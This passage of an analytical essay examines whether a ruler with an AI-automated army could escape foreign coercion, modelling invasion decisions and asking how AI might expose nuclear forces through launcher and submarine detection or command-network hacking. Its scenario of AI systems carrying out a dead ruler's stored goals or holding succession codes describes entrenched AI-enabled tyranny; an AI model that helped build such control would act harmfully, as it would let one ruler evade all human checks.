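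Violent deaths appear to matter more. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009) collected data on 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They compared the successes with the failures because luck largely determines whether a bullet hits or just misses. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt.

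This design is better for finding what a killing causes, but it relies on few killings of autocrats, and most of the killers came from inside the country. A killing by a foreign government with aircraft overhead may provoke a different reaction. Even if the result is correct, it means that most killings of autocrats did not bring democracy.

The effect of removing a leader also depends on timing and on who could succeed him. In July 1944 Stauffenberg's fellow conspirators were ready to replace Hitler and negotiate, whereas in Iran the likely successors were loyal to the system.

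### An automated regime and its ruler

Bombing would coerce an automated regime less easily. Punishing a country from the air works, if at all, by turning the population or the elite against the ruler, and he would no longer need either. Leaflets helped persuade soldiers in Iraq's al-Nida Division to go home, but they would not work on robots. Bombs could still deny the ruler the means to fight by destroying robots, factories and the data centres that run them. But if no rebels or defectors could use the damage, the attacker would have to send an army or let the ruler repair it.

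Killing the ruler of an automated autocracy could matter much more than killing Iran's supreme leader did. The Islamic Republic could survive his death because it had 88 clerics to name a successor, officers to replace the dead and thousands of people whose safety depended on the system. A ruler who had automated his government might have discarded most such people. If his machines took orders from him alone, his death would leave no one entitled to command them. They might stop, or carry on with their last instructions while the few people left at the top fought over his access codes.

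A ruler could prevent this by choosing an heir, but political scientists have long recognised that an heir gains a motive to kill him. Human rulers therefore often leave the succession unclear, which makes a struggle after their death more likely. An AI system could avoid this problem by keeping the heir's name secret, even from the heir, and transferring command only once it had confirmed the ruler's death. It could also refuse an heir who had taken part in the killing. That rule would not block the transfer after a foreign strike, so command would pass smoothly.

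An autocrat might not need an heir. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is feasible for AI systems to go on applying a stored record of his goals after his death, in which case killing him would not stop the regime from pursuing them.

Outsiders would have trouble finding out which arrangement was in place. The ruler would have good reason to announce a succession plan even if he had none, because a plan would reduce the gain from killing him. An attacker who believed him might hold back, while one who did not might kill him and find the machines still running. Outsiders already face a related difficulty in Iran, where the government has issued orders for nine months in the name of a man the public has not seen, and they cannot tell whether he makes the decisions. With an automated army, a person who had secretly obtained a dead ruler's credentials could issue orders in his name without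 persuading any generals.

A successor might still yield to threats, as Rodríguez did, but only if that successor were a human who valued their life or income above the founder's wishes and had the authority to change the machines' orders. A cautious founder could withhold that authority, leaving a foreign government with nobody it could usefully threaten.

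## When outside powers choose to invade, and when none would

A foreign government that cannot bomb or threaten a ruler into giving way can still send an army, but most dictators have ruled countries that no government thought worth invading. The decision to invade depends on what the government's leaders expect to gain from the regime's fall, what they expect to lose in the war, and whether they have an easier way to protect themselves.

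### A model of the decision

In a simple model, a government invades if

p × V > C + q × D

Here p is the chance that the invasion removes the regime, V is what its removal is worth to the invading government, and C is the cost of the war and the occupation. q is the chance of catastrophic retaliation, above all with nuclear weapons, and D is the damage it would do. Nobody can measure these quantities on a common scale, so the numbers below only illustrate how the terms interact.

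Suppose an invasion has a 0.9 chance of success (p), success is worth 100 to the invading government (V), and invading costs 40 (C). If the regime cannot retaliate, the expected gain of 90 exceeds the cost, and the government invades. A 1% chance of retaliation that would do damage of 10,000 raises the expected cost by 100, to 140, and the government does not invade. Any chance of such retaliation above 0.5% would be enough to stop it.

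| Situation | p × V | C + q × D | Invade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophic retaliation | 90 | 40 | Yes |
| A 1% chance of retaliation, with D = 10,000 | 90 | 140 | No |
| No retaliation, but defenders who never desert (p = 0.7, C = 80) | 70 | 80 | No |
| No retaliation, but the invader can contain the regime instead (V = 40) | 36 | 40 | No |

In the last row, V is lower because an invader gains only what it could not get by easier means. An article in E-International Relations, a website for academic writing on world politics, argues that deterrence works well even against nuclear-armed states and has kept North Korea from going to war since 1953. If a guarded border already keeps a regime's neighbours safe, overthrowing the regime adds little to their safety, though the border does not help the people living under the regime.

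V also depends on how much the invader cares about those people. It equals S + w × H, where S is the invader's own gain in security or wealth, H is the gain to the regime's subjects, and w is the weight the invader gives to them, from 0 to 1. Suppose S is only 20, but H is 1,000 because the regime is murderous. With p at 0.9, C at 40 and no risk of retaliation, the government would invade if w were above about 0.024, or roughly a fortieth of the weight it gives its own citizens. Governments have often left murderous regimes alone, so either they give foreigners less weight than that or they expect wars to cost far more than in this example.

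A regime can also survive because its enemies wait for each other to invade. Suppose ten neighbouring states would each gain 30 from its fall. Their combined gain of 300 would be many times the losses from a war. But a state that invaded alone would expect to gain 27 and lose 40, so each would rather let another state invade.

The model doesn't account for leaders acting on mistaken estimates of V and C. In 2003 the American government overestimated V because it wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and it underestimated C because it expected a much shorter occupation than the one that followed.

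### What has provoked attempts to remove a regime

Only a small fraction of wars between states aim to overthrow a government, whereas rebels in civil wars almost always want to take over the state (*Civil War Termination*, 2013). More often, a war between states starts over something else and its aims grow.

Suzanne Werner's *Absolute and limited war* (1995) examined which states that fought wars had a new regime imposed on them. Six factors had a significant and sizable effect. Three measure the opponent's opportunity, which affects p and C in the model: whether the state won or lost, how heavy its losses were, and how strong it was relative to the opponent. The other three measure the opponent's willingness, which corresponds to V: how heavy the opponent's losses were, whether the state had already changed its regime during the war, and how far the two systems of government differed. A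 government that has suffered heavy losses may want to ensure that it never has to fight the same enemy again, as the Allies wanted in 1945. Werner's states were already at war, so her results do not explain why the wars began.

A state's willingness to invade can change quickly while its strength relative to the target stays about the same. In early 1998 the United States came close to attacking Iraq. In Emory Report's *Werner studies the aims of war and the cost of peace* (1998), Werner said that Washington clearly wanted a new regime in Baghdad and was clearly the stronger side, but that possible discontent at home and wavering support abroad made it reluctant to declare regime change as an aim. The United States invaded five years later. Iraq had not become much weaker, but the attacks of September 2001 had made American leaders far less willing to tolerate hostile regimes.

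The Taliban's fall followed a similar change. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at the group's camps in Afghanistan but did not try to remove the Taliban government that sheltered it. The United States overthrew the Taliban only after al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people on American soil.

Another common trigger for invasion has been an attack on a neighbour. Julius Nyerere had refused to recognise Idi Amin's government since 1971, and in 1972 he let Ugandan exiles launch an invasion from Tanzania, which failed. He sent his own army to Kampala only after Amin had seized Tanzanian territory. But such an attack does not always lead to the ruler's removal. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power, partly because American leaders feared a long occupation.

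Great powers have also removed governments that seemed to be leaving their sphere of influence. Villa, Arnon and Reiter (2022), in *Causes of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change*, studied American attempts from 1947 to 1989, including covert and failed ones. When a state that accepted American leadership expropriated property, the United States became more likely to try to remove its government. They argue that Washington saw expropriation as a sign that the country might leave its camp or join the Soviet one. Their data did not support the theory that businesses with money at stake drove these attempts.

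Guatemala shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. President Jacobo Árbenz expropriated land belonging to the American-owned United Fruit Company, which hurt the company and also alarmed officials who feared communism. The CIA organised his overthrow in 1954. The findings of Villa and colleagues suggest that fear of communism mattered more across the whole period, but they cover only one great power during one rivalry. The coup removed an elected president, and soldiers ruled Guatemala for most of the next three decades. A great power that intervenes out of fear of communism has no particular interest in ending autocracy.

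### Weakness at home as an invitation

Most disputes between a strong state and a weak one could end in a bargain, since the weaker side has good reason to avoid a war it would lose. In *Toppling Foreign Governments*, the political scientist Melissa Willard-Foster asks why strong states sometimes overthrow the weaker government instead. She analyses 133 cases over two centuries, from covert operations to full invasions, and describes the victims as "the weak and the friendless". She finds that the main cause is the targeted leader's weakness at home. Such a leader resists foreign demands because he could lose power by giving in. His domestic opponents are also willing to work with the foreign power, which makes overthrowing him look easy.

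In her version of the model, a government invades only if the expected gain from war also exceeds what it could get from the best available deal. One pair of cases she studies is Soviet policy towards Poland and Hungary in 1956. In October, Soviet leaders accepted Władysław Gomułka as the new head of Poland's Communist Party. He had the support of much of the country and promised to keep Poland in the Soviet alliance. In Hungary, Imre Nagy could not control an armed uprising, and Moscow found other Hungarian communists ready to replace him. The Soviet army attacked Budapest on 4 November.

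She also compares Libya in 2003 and 2011. Muammar Gaddafi faced no serious revolt in 2003, and he traded his weapons programmes for better relations with the West. In 2011 half the country was in revolt. He called for a ceasefire just after the foreign intervention began, but by then the United States had decided that ousting him was better than negotiating.

If Willard-Foster is right, an internally automated regime, whose machines had replaced its police and soldiers, would be an unlikely target. Its ruler could make concessions to a foreign power without fearing a coup, and an invader would find no organised opposition to work with. Hitler was overthrown despite his strength at home, but he had attacked most of his neighbours and refused every bargain the Allies might have accepted. Outsiders would have a reason to negotiate with a ruler who had a loyal machine army and modest ambitions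 abroad, and little chance of overthrowing him easily. They might still doubt that he would keep his promises, because no parliament, party or army could hold him to them.

### Cambodia and the weight of cruelty

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, took power in Cambodia in April 1975 and ruled for less than four years. 80,000 Hours says they murdered about a quarter of the population. Refugees described the killings from the first months, and a French priest, François Ponchaud, published a book about them in 1977, but no government sent an army to stop them.

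Vietnam, which was also communist, kept diplomatic relations with the Khmer Rouge for most of this time. The two governments fell out over their border. Khmer Rouge troops raided Vietnamese villages repeatedly in 1977, and in April 1978 they killed more than 3,000 people in and around the village of Ba Chuc. Vietnam also worried about China, its northern neighbour, which was arming the Khmer Rouge. On 25 December 1978 about 150,000 Vietnamese troops invaded, and on 7 January 1979 they took the capital, Phnom Penh.

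Vietnam told the United Nations that it had defended its own border and that Cambodians had overthrown their rulers in a separate uprising. It did not claim a right to rescue Cambodians. The nature of the fallen regime did not persuade other governments to accept the invasion. France's delegate warned the Security Council that it would be dangerous to let states overthrow a government because it was detestable. The General Assembly let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. In February 1979 China invaded northern Vietnam and withdrew after about a month. Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for ten years, while Western countries withheld aid from Vietnam.

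Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia removed the Khmer Rouge, one of the worst regimes of the century, from power, and Vietnam suffered heavily for it. If the Khmer Rouge had not attacked across the border, Vietnam would have had much less reason to invade, and no other country was preparing to.

Other governments that killed on a vast scale never faced an invasion for it. Millions died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, and the United States established diplomatic relations with Moscow in November 1933. Tens of millions died in China's Great Leap Forward, and hundreds of thousands or more in North Korea's famine of the 1990s. These states were large, well armed or protected by a great power, so the likely losses in a war could explain why outsiders held back. That cannot explain the case of Equatorial Guinea, a country of about 300,000 people that Francisco Macías Nguema ruled from 1968 until his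 nephew overthrew him in 1979. By common estimates, a third of the population had fled or died by then. A few battalions could have removed him, but no foreign government sent them.

France did remove a dictator that same year. It had long financed Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who had crowned himself emperor of the Central African Republic. In April 1979 his guards killed about a hundred schoolchildren, and in September French troops installed his predecessor while Bokassa was in Libya seeking Gaddafi's help. France acted partly out of outrage at the killings and partly because it risked losing a client to a rival. Outside powers also cited the protection of civilians when they intervened in Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011. All three targets were far weaker than the states that attacked them.

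A regime's cruelty matters more to outsiders when its effects cross a border. In 1971 the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh drove about ten million refugees into India, which armed the rebels and then went to war that December. A regime with automated surveillance of all its inhabitants and its entire border could prevent such an exodus. It could also keep out the journalists and priests who would otherwise report what was happening. Both would make outside powers less likely to have a reason to intervene.

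### The rule against conquest

For most of history, a conqueror could keep what he took. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force against another state's territory or independence, and most governments refuse to recognise borders changed by force. This lowers V, because a conqueror gains less, and raises C, because he can expect sanctions and lost allies. 80,000 Hours notes that hardly any state has openly tried to conquer a large territory in the past half-century, but warns against taking much comfort from this, since 50 years is a short time and Russia has invaded Ukraine.

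Ukraine offers mixed evidence on the strength of the rule against conquest. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn the invasion, and in October 143 rejected Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions. Western governments imposed severe sanctions and supplied weapons, and hardly any government recognised the annexations. But no state sent its own army to drive Russia out, as the coalition had done for Kuwait. In February 2025 a resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity received only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it. By then Russia held about a fifth of the country. The war has harmed Russia so much that few governments would want to repeat it, though much of that harm came from Ukraine's resistance rather than from the rule.

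The rule against conquest protects borders better than it protects rulers. The United States and its allies removed the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq without annexing any land. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president and did not return him when UN officials objected. A strong rule would still help a cautious dictator, since it protects his territory however he governs it. If he attacks a neighbour, as Amin did, he gives other states a justification for fighting him. An automated regime would therefore be safest if it oppressed only its own population.

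A weaker rule against invasion would probably lead to more invasions, but nothing would ensure that they targeted the worst regimes. Russia, for example, attacked a country with competitive elections.

### Allies as protectors

States that have promised to defend each other have a reason to fight when a dictator attacks an ally, long before the dictator reaches their own borders. The article in E-International Relations credits deterrence with keeping the Soviet Union and China from attacking American allies for decades. That is hard to prove, because nobody knows which attacks they would otherwise have made. Ukraine had no ally bound to defend it, and no other state's army has fought on its side.

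A dictator's allies can also defeat an invasion. In October 1950 American, South Korean and other troops under the UN flag took Pyongyang, and North Korea's regime seemed finished. Chinese armies then crossed the border and drove the UN forces back. The regime has now lasted more than 75 years.

80,000 Hours argues that a permanent totalitarian superpower would be bad for everyone else, so most other countries have a strong incentive to prevent one. In the online notes *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus doubts this because autocracies often cooperate, citing Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and imperial Japan, and today's loose grouping of Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. He puts the autocracies' share of the world economy at 20–25% and, in what he calls a naive extrapolation, suggests that such a coalition might control a similar share of humanity's future. The rest of the world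 might accept this if attacking the coalition were hard, or if it cared more about national sovereignty and its own comfort than about the people living under those regimes.

Autocracies have a mixed record as allies. Germany signed a pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and invaded it in 1941. Vietnam and the Khmer Rouge had fought on the same side until 1975. In 2026 no ally saved Nicolás Maduro or Ali Khamenei, although Cuban personnel died in the raid that seized Maduro. But Althaus's argument requires only that autocracies leave one another alone, as most states do most of the time.

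### A world without outsiders

The decisions discussed so far require another state that could invade. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers what would happen if there were none. Totalitarian regimes, which demand complete submission from the whole population, have been short-lived, and he asks whether that was inherent or a matter of luck. In an extract published on Econlib in 2005, he argues that their weakness is succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao. To last, a regime needs successors who share the founder's beliefs. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and the exposure weakens their belief. A world government would have no such rivals. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is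 movement towards world government, and that the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

Ilya Somin, a law professor, makes a similar argument in an essay for the Cato Institute. He says rival, relatively free societies have historically been the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes, because they can overthrow a regime by force or inspire its subjects by example. They also take in people who flee. A world government that began as a democracy might not stay one. Somin imagines a 1% chance each year that it falls to a dictator, which would mean about a 63% chance that it falls within a century.

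Most of these checks work by changing minds inside the country, so automation would weaken them and leave foreign force as the main check. Capable rivals would therefore matter more against an automated regime than they did against Stalin's. Such rivals exist today. No country produces more than a quarter of the world's GDP (Rose Hadshar, *Extreme power concentration*, 2025).

Caplan put a number on his worry, which he repeated on Econlib in 2008. He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours also quotes his estimates for particular conditions:

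- If the number of independent countries does not fall, 0.1%.
- If it falls to one, 25%.
- If cheap genetic screening for personality traits arrives and parents stay free to choose, 3%.
- If it arrives and governments regulate it extensively, 10%.

The gap between his estimates for a world with many countries and a world with only one shows how much he relies on rival countries. If those were the only two possible outcomes, his overall figure of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state.

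80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries to use it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3%, which it rounds to "below 1%". At the same rate, the chance over ten centuries would be about 3%, close to Caplan's figure. But the rate would probably change, because the technology is more likely to exist in later centuries.

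Neither estimate is based on observed frequencies. The 5% chance of success depends partly on resistance from the rest of the world. If outsiders did not resist and the chance were 50%, the total would be about 3% for this century alone.

The calculation also covers only a ruler who gains a decisive advantage over his rivals. In the same article, 80,000 Hours suggests totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future if a regime entrenches itself in one powerful country without conquering the rest. Althaus thinks the chance of lasting control over a non-trivial share of the future is perhaps above 1%, considerably higher than the chance of control over all of it. A regime with only partial control would still face outsiders, and its survival would depend on whether any of them chose to attack.

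### The costs of keeping rivals

Foreign rivals can also help a dictator. An essay published by the Mises Institute argues that in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, perpetual cold war among three superpowers is the key to totalitarian rule inside each of them. One reader of Caplan's 2005 extract similarly argued that a world government would have no external enemy to use as an excuse for extraordinary powers. Iran's authorities reportedly used that excuse when they made new arrests during the war of 2026.

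In Orwell's novel the three powers also stop using atomic bombs once their rulers realise that a few more would end their own power. Such rivals don't check one another's rule, because each regime is content to let the others survive. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, Caplan calls this nuclear restraint probably the least plausible part of the book, since leaders fanatical enough to start a nuclear war would be unlikely to stop in time. His doubt is a reason to fear war between such states, but not to expect that war would free anyone. Competition could also help create an automated regime if a government rushed AI systems into its army to keep up with a rival.

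Another objection is that the world may need common institutions to deal with other dangers. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century. If that rate stayed constant, the risk over a thousand years would be 84%. The paper notes that several theories of international relations predict a single world system of governance, which could be a reason to expect the risk to fall.

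People who accept something like Ord's figure might reasonably prefer a world state even with Caplan's 25% risk of lasting tyranny. Caplan does not accept that figure. In his 2008 post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only other catastrophe that gave him pause, and warned that exaggerated fears of disaster might become the rationale for world government. So most of the disagreement is about how large the other dangers are. Advances in AI since 2008 have made his dismissal of AI risk harder to defend, but they have also made lasting tyranny easier to imagine.

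Somin thinks the choice is avoidable, because a few major powers could handle most global problems by agreement. He cites the World Trade Organization and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer. Both left governments independent. Dangerous AI or engineered diseases may be harder to control this way, since one defector could do great harm and inspectors would need far more intrusive access. 80,000 Hours accepts that strong international institutions might be necessary but fears that a totalitarian group could capture them, and says it does not know how to weigh that need against that risk.

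It also suggests that countries might one day jointly monitor where developers build advanced AI, and combine this with technology for shutting systems down remotely. This could let outsiders disable an automated army without invading. But a ruler who planned to depend on that army would have a strong reason to keep it outside the scheme, and whoever controlled the shutdown mechanism could use it against any country.

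## Nuclear weapons as protection against invasion, and what AI could do to them

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even while its own army is losing. No foreign army has overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state, so an automated regime with nuclear weapons might be safe from attack from abroad as well as from revolt at home. But AI could weaken this protection if it let an attacker find and destroy the weapons before the ruler could use them.

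### The record since 1945

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and South Africa built six before dismantling them around 1990. These ten states have had the weapons for a combined total of about 500 years, roughly 170 of them under autocratic governments. Since 1946, foreign powers have ended an average of 0.22% of autocracies a year. At that rate, they would have ended about 0.4 autocracies in 170 years, so there was about a 70% chance that they would end none even if nuclear weapons made no difference. Most of these states would also have been hard to conquer without nuclear weapons.

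Attackers' choices in particular wars are better evidence. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which almost certainly had nuclear weapons but has never admitted it, to regain land that Israel had taken in 1967. Egypt planned to hold a strip east of the Suez Canal. Fear of nuclear weapons may have kept these aims small, but the Egyptian army also couldn't advance far without leaving the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles.

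Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes this as an attempt to use a nuclear arsenal to make India accept the new dividing line. The attempt failed. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days. India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, but neither side sent an army across the border.

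Ukraine went further in August 2024, when its troops took more than 1,000 square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region. Russia took until the following spring to drive most of them out, and it did not use nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies had earlier put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed, according to a press report that Schwartz and Horowitz cite. The Kursk operation shows that a nuclear-armed ruler may tolerate the loss of some territory, but it never threatened Moscow or Vladimir Putin's hold on power, so it does not show what he would do if he were about to lose them.

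The political scientist James Fearon explains this difference in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a much stronger opponent. A ruler probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so nuclear weapons protect best against attacks that would end his regime.

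Nuclear weapons do not protect a ruler from people within his own country. The Soviet regime collapsed in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of warheads, and Pakistan's army overthrew an elected government in 1999, a year after the country's first nuclear tests. An automated regime would have far less to fear from internal collapse or a coup.

### North Korea, Libya and Iran

Fearon uses North Korea to show how much a small nuclear arsenal can protect a weak state. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a great power's protection to survive a determined attack. Fearon thinks that North Korea no longer needs an ally to deter an invasion, and that the United States' superiority in warheads and wealth has not given it any noticeable power to stop the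 nuclear programme.

But North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, 53 years after the Korean War, and its regime had survived until then without one. It had China as an ally and artillery that could shell Seoul, the South Korean capital. In 1994 American officials considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site and held back partly because they feared a war that would kill huge numbers of South Koreans. Nuclear weapons have made an invasion even less attractive, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody was about to invade.

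Libya is the usual example of the danger of disarming. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in December 2003, and less than eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. An invasion had already toppled Saddam Hussein, who had no nuclear weapons. Iran, which had stopped short of building a nuclear weapon, was attacked in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine is sometimes cited too because it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, though it never had the means to launch them.

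Gaddafi gave up less than this argument assumes. His technicians had bought centrifuges and a warhead design but were years away from building a bomb. Warheads might have deterred NATO's air strikes in 2011, but they would not have stopped his soldiers from defecting.

A nuclear weapons programme can also provoke an attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and fear of an Iranian bomb was a main reason for the strikes on Iran. A ruler is in most danger when his enemies believe he is close to having a weapon but does not yet have one. North Korea got through this period with the help of its artillery and China, protections that most other states could not copy. An automated regime's safety would therefore depend heavily on whether it had nuclear weapons before its neighbours began to fear it. The United States and China, which lead AI development, already have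 them.

### What a second strike requires

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if some of it would survive one. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after a first attack a second-strike capability. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and command systems to prevent that retaliation. One that destroyed every weapon would be a "splendid first strike".

To protect its nuclear weapons, the United States keeps them in hardened silos, on submarines and on bombers. Russia and China do the same and also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said an attacker could defeat such forces by destroying the weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles that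 survive.

If an attacker has an independent chance k of destroying each of n weapons, the probability that it destroys them all is kⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | 30 weapons | 300 weapons | 1,500 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 74% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% | 22% |

If an attacker has a 99% chance of hitting each weapon, and each hit is independent of the others, it has about a three-in-four chance of disarming a state with 30 weapons but almost no chance against a state with 1,500. Building more warheads is therefore a simple countermeasure, and China has been expanding its arsenal quickly. In practice the chances are not independent, because one breakthrough in sensors might expose every submarine at once, and one successful trick might save a whole class of launchers. Missing even one submarine could also leave the defender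 with as many as 200 warheads.

### Finding mobile launchers

Missile trucks survive by hiding and moving. Crews park under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and drive at night or under thick cloud. Before modern AI, this tended to work. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but the US Air Force's later survey confirmed no kills.

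AI could help find truck-mounted missile launchers because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. In unclassified models of an attack on these launchers, the attacker works out roughly where a truck must be and bombards that area with nuclear weapons, so it does not need the exact position. Winter-Levy thinks AI might shrink the area by orders of magnitude, and that pictures of the trucks China shows in parades could help train the software.

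Austin Long of MIT writes in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that machine learning already does much of the first sorting of satellite images for America's geospatial intelligence agency, and that planners base many of their targets on such images. But no published test shows how often such software finds a hidden missile truck whose crew is trying to deceive it.

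The countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang nets over roads, build decoy trucks, drive faster or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald, formerly of Carnegie, on such measures. Most of them don't require AI as good as the attacker's. But a small country has fewer roads to hide on, and a state with a few dozen missiles has less room for error. A regime the size of North Korea would probably be the first to lose this contest.

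### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, which are getting quieter while growing ship traffic makes the sea noisier. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

An AI system could look for submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, such as underwater microphones, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that might pick up a wake. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation describes a more ambitious version in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Radar satellites would watch the oceans continuously, and satellites with lasers would look for submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would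 then follow each submarine they found. The United States plans to launch the first of its own radar satellites in 2028, but the rest of the system is a projection.

Winter-Levy doubts that using drones and sensors to find submarines would work well enough. Most underwater drones cannot travel far or communicate secretly over long distances, and some of the millions of fixed sensors needed would have to sit in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. Defenders can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China keep their submarines close to home, where they can protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if submarines in the oceans did become easy to find, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively, which no hostile navy can enter.

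From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States could often follow Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. This period is the best real-world evidence that a submarine force can become vulnerable, though even then the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal. The naval analyst Tom Stefanick, whom Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

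### Attacking the command network

A nuclear force also needs warning of an attack, leaders who can decide how to respond and a way to send the order. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. AI could help an attacker track airborne or mobile command posts. It would help little against bunkers 700 metres underground, because the attacker already knows where they are and cannot destroy them.

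Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command network, and the most uncertain. An intruder would have to stay undetected inside the network for a long time and could never test the attack on the real system. The attack's main use might be to delay a launch order for long enough to destroy the weapons. Measurements show that AI systems have recently become very good at finding flaws in software, but there is no public measurement of how they would do against a nuclear command network.

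Fearon proposes disconnecting these systems more thoroughly from other networks and relying on printed tables of random codes. Disconnection doesn't protect them completely, since American and Israeli programmers got the Stuxnet program into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant. A defender can also arrange for retaliation that doesn't need a working network. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister leaves instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

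Merely having a way into an enemy's network may increase the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a flaw in the other side's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

### Shooting down what survives

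An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy every weapon on the ground. Those defences would have to pick out warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour of launch. AI might predict the warheads' paths faster and distinguish them from decoys. But the country under attack can add decoys more cheaply than the attacker can add interceptors, and can disguise its missile tests to feed the attacker's software misleading data. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

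In the Cold War both superpowers feared that a side with very effective defences might feel safe enough to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a deliberate choice to stay vulnerable for this reason. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Fearon thinks this contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles under any missile shield. A state could also get around a shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked the airfields of Russia's long-range bombers with drones it had hidden in trucks and driven deep into Russia. The operation showed how hard it is to stop smuggled weapons, and that a state without nuclear weapons can damage part of a nuclear force.

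### Doing it all at once

An attacker would have to do all of this within minutes and get it right the first time. AI could help coordinate the strikes. Long describes a system that detects when a missile has failed and works out whether another can cover its target without leaving a gap elsewhere. But nobody could rehearse the whole operation, and Fearon argues that without tests, even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

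Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in his 2023 book on AI and nuclear war. He argues from theoretical computer science that no computer could combine the data from so many sensors in time if the enemy is spreading decoys. He also expects AI to make deception better. Winter-Levy considers the problem very hard but would not call it unsolvable.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued the opposite for 20 years. In 2006 they warned that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, because American weapons had become accurate enough to threaten Russia's whole arsenal. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that they were still defending this warning 17 years later. In 2017 they stressed that accurate missiles can destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Pimpale uses this work to argue that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands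 of people instead of millions, which would make a government more willing to order one. Tests have firmly established the accuracy of modern missiles, but estimates of how a full attack would turn out come from models.

RAND researchers warned early that even a limited improvement in one country's ability to target another's nuclear weapons could do harm. After workshops in 2017, they concluded that AI could quickly improve that ability (Government Executive, 2018). The threatened country might then build more nuclear weapons, or even consider striking first.

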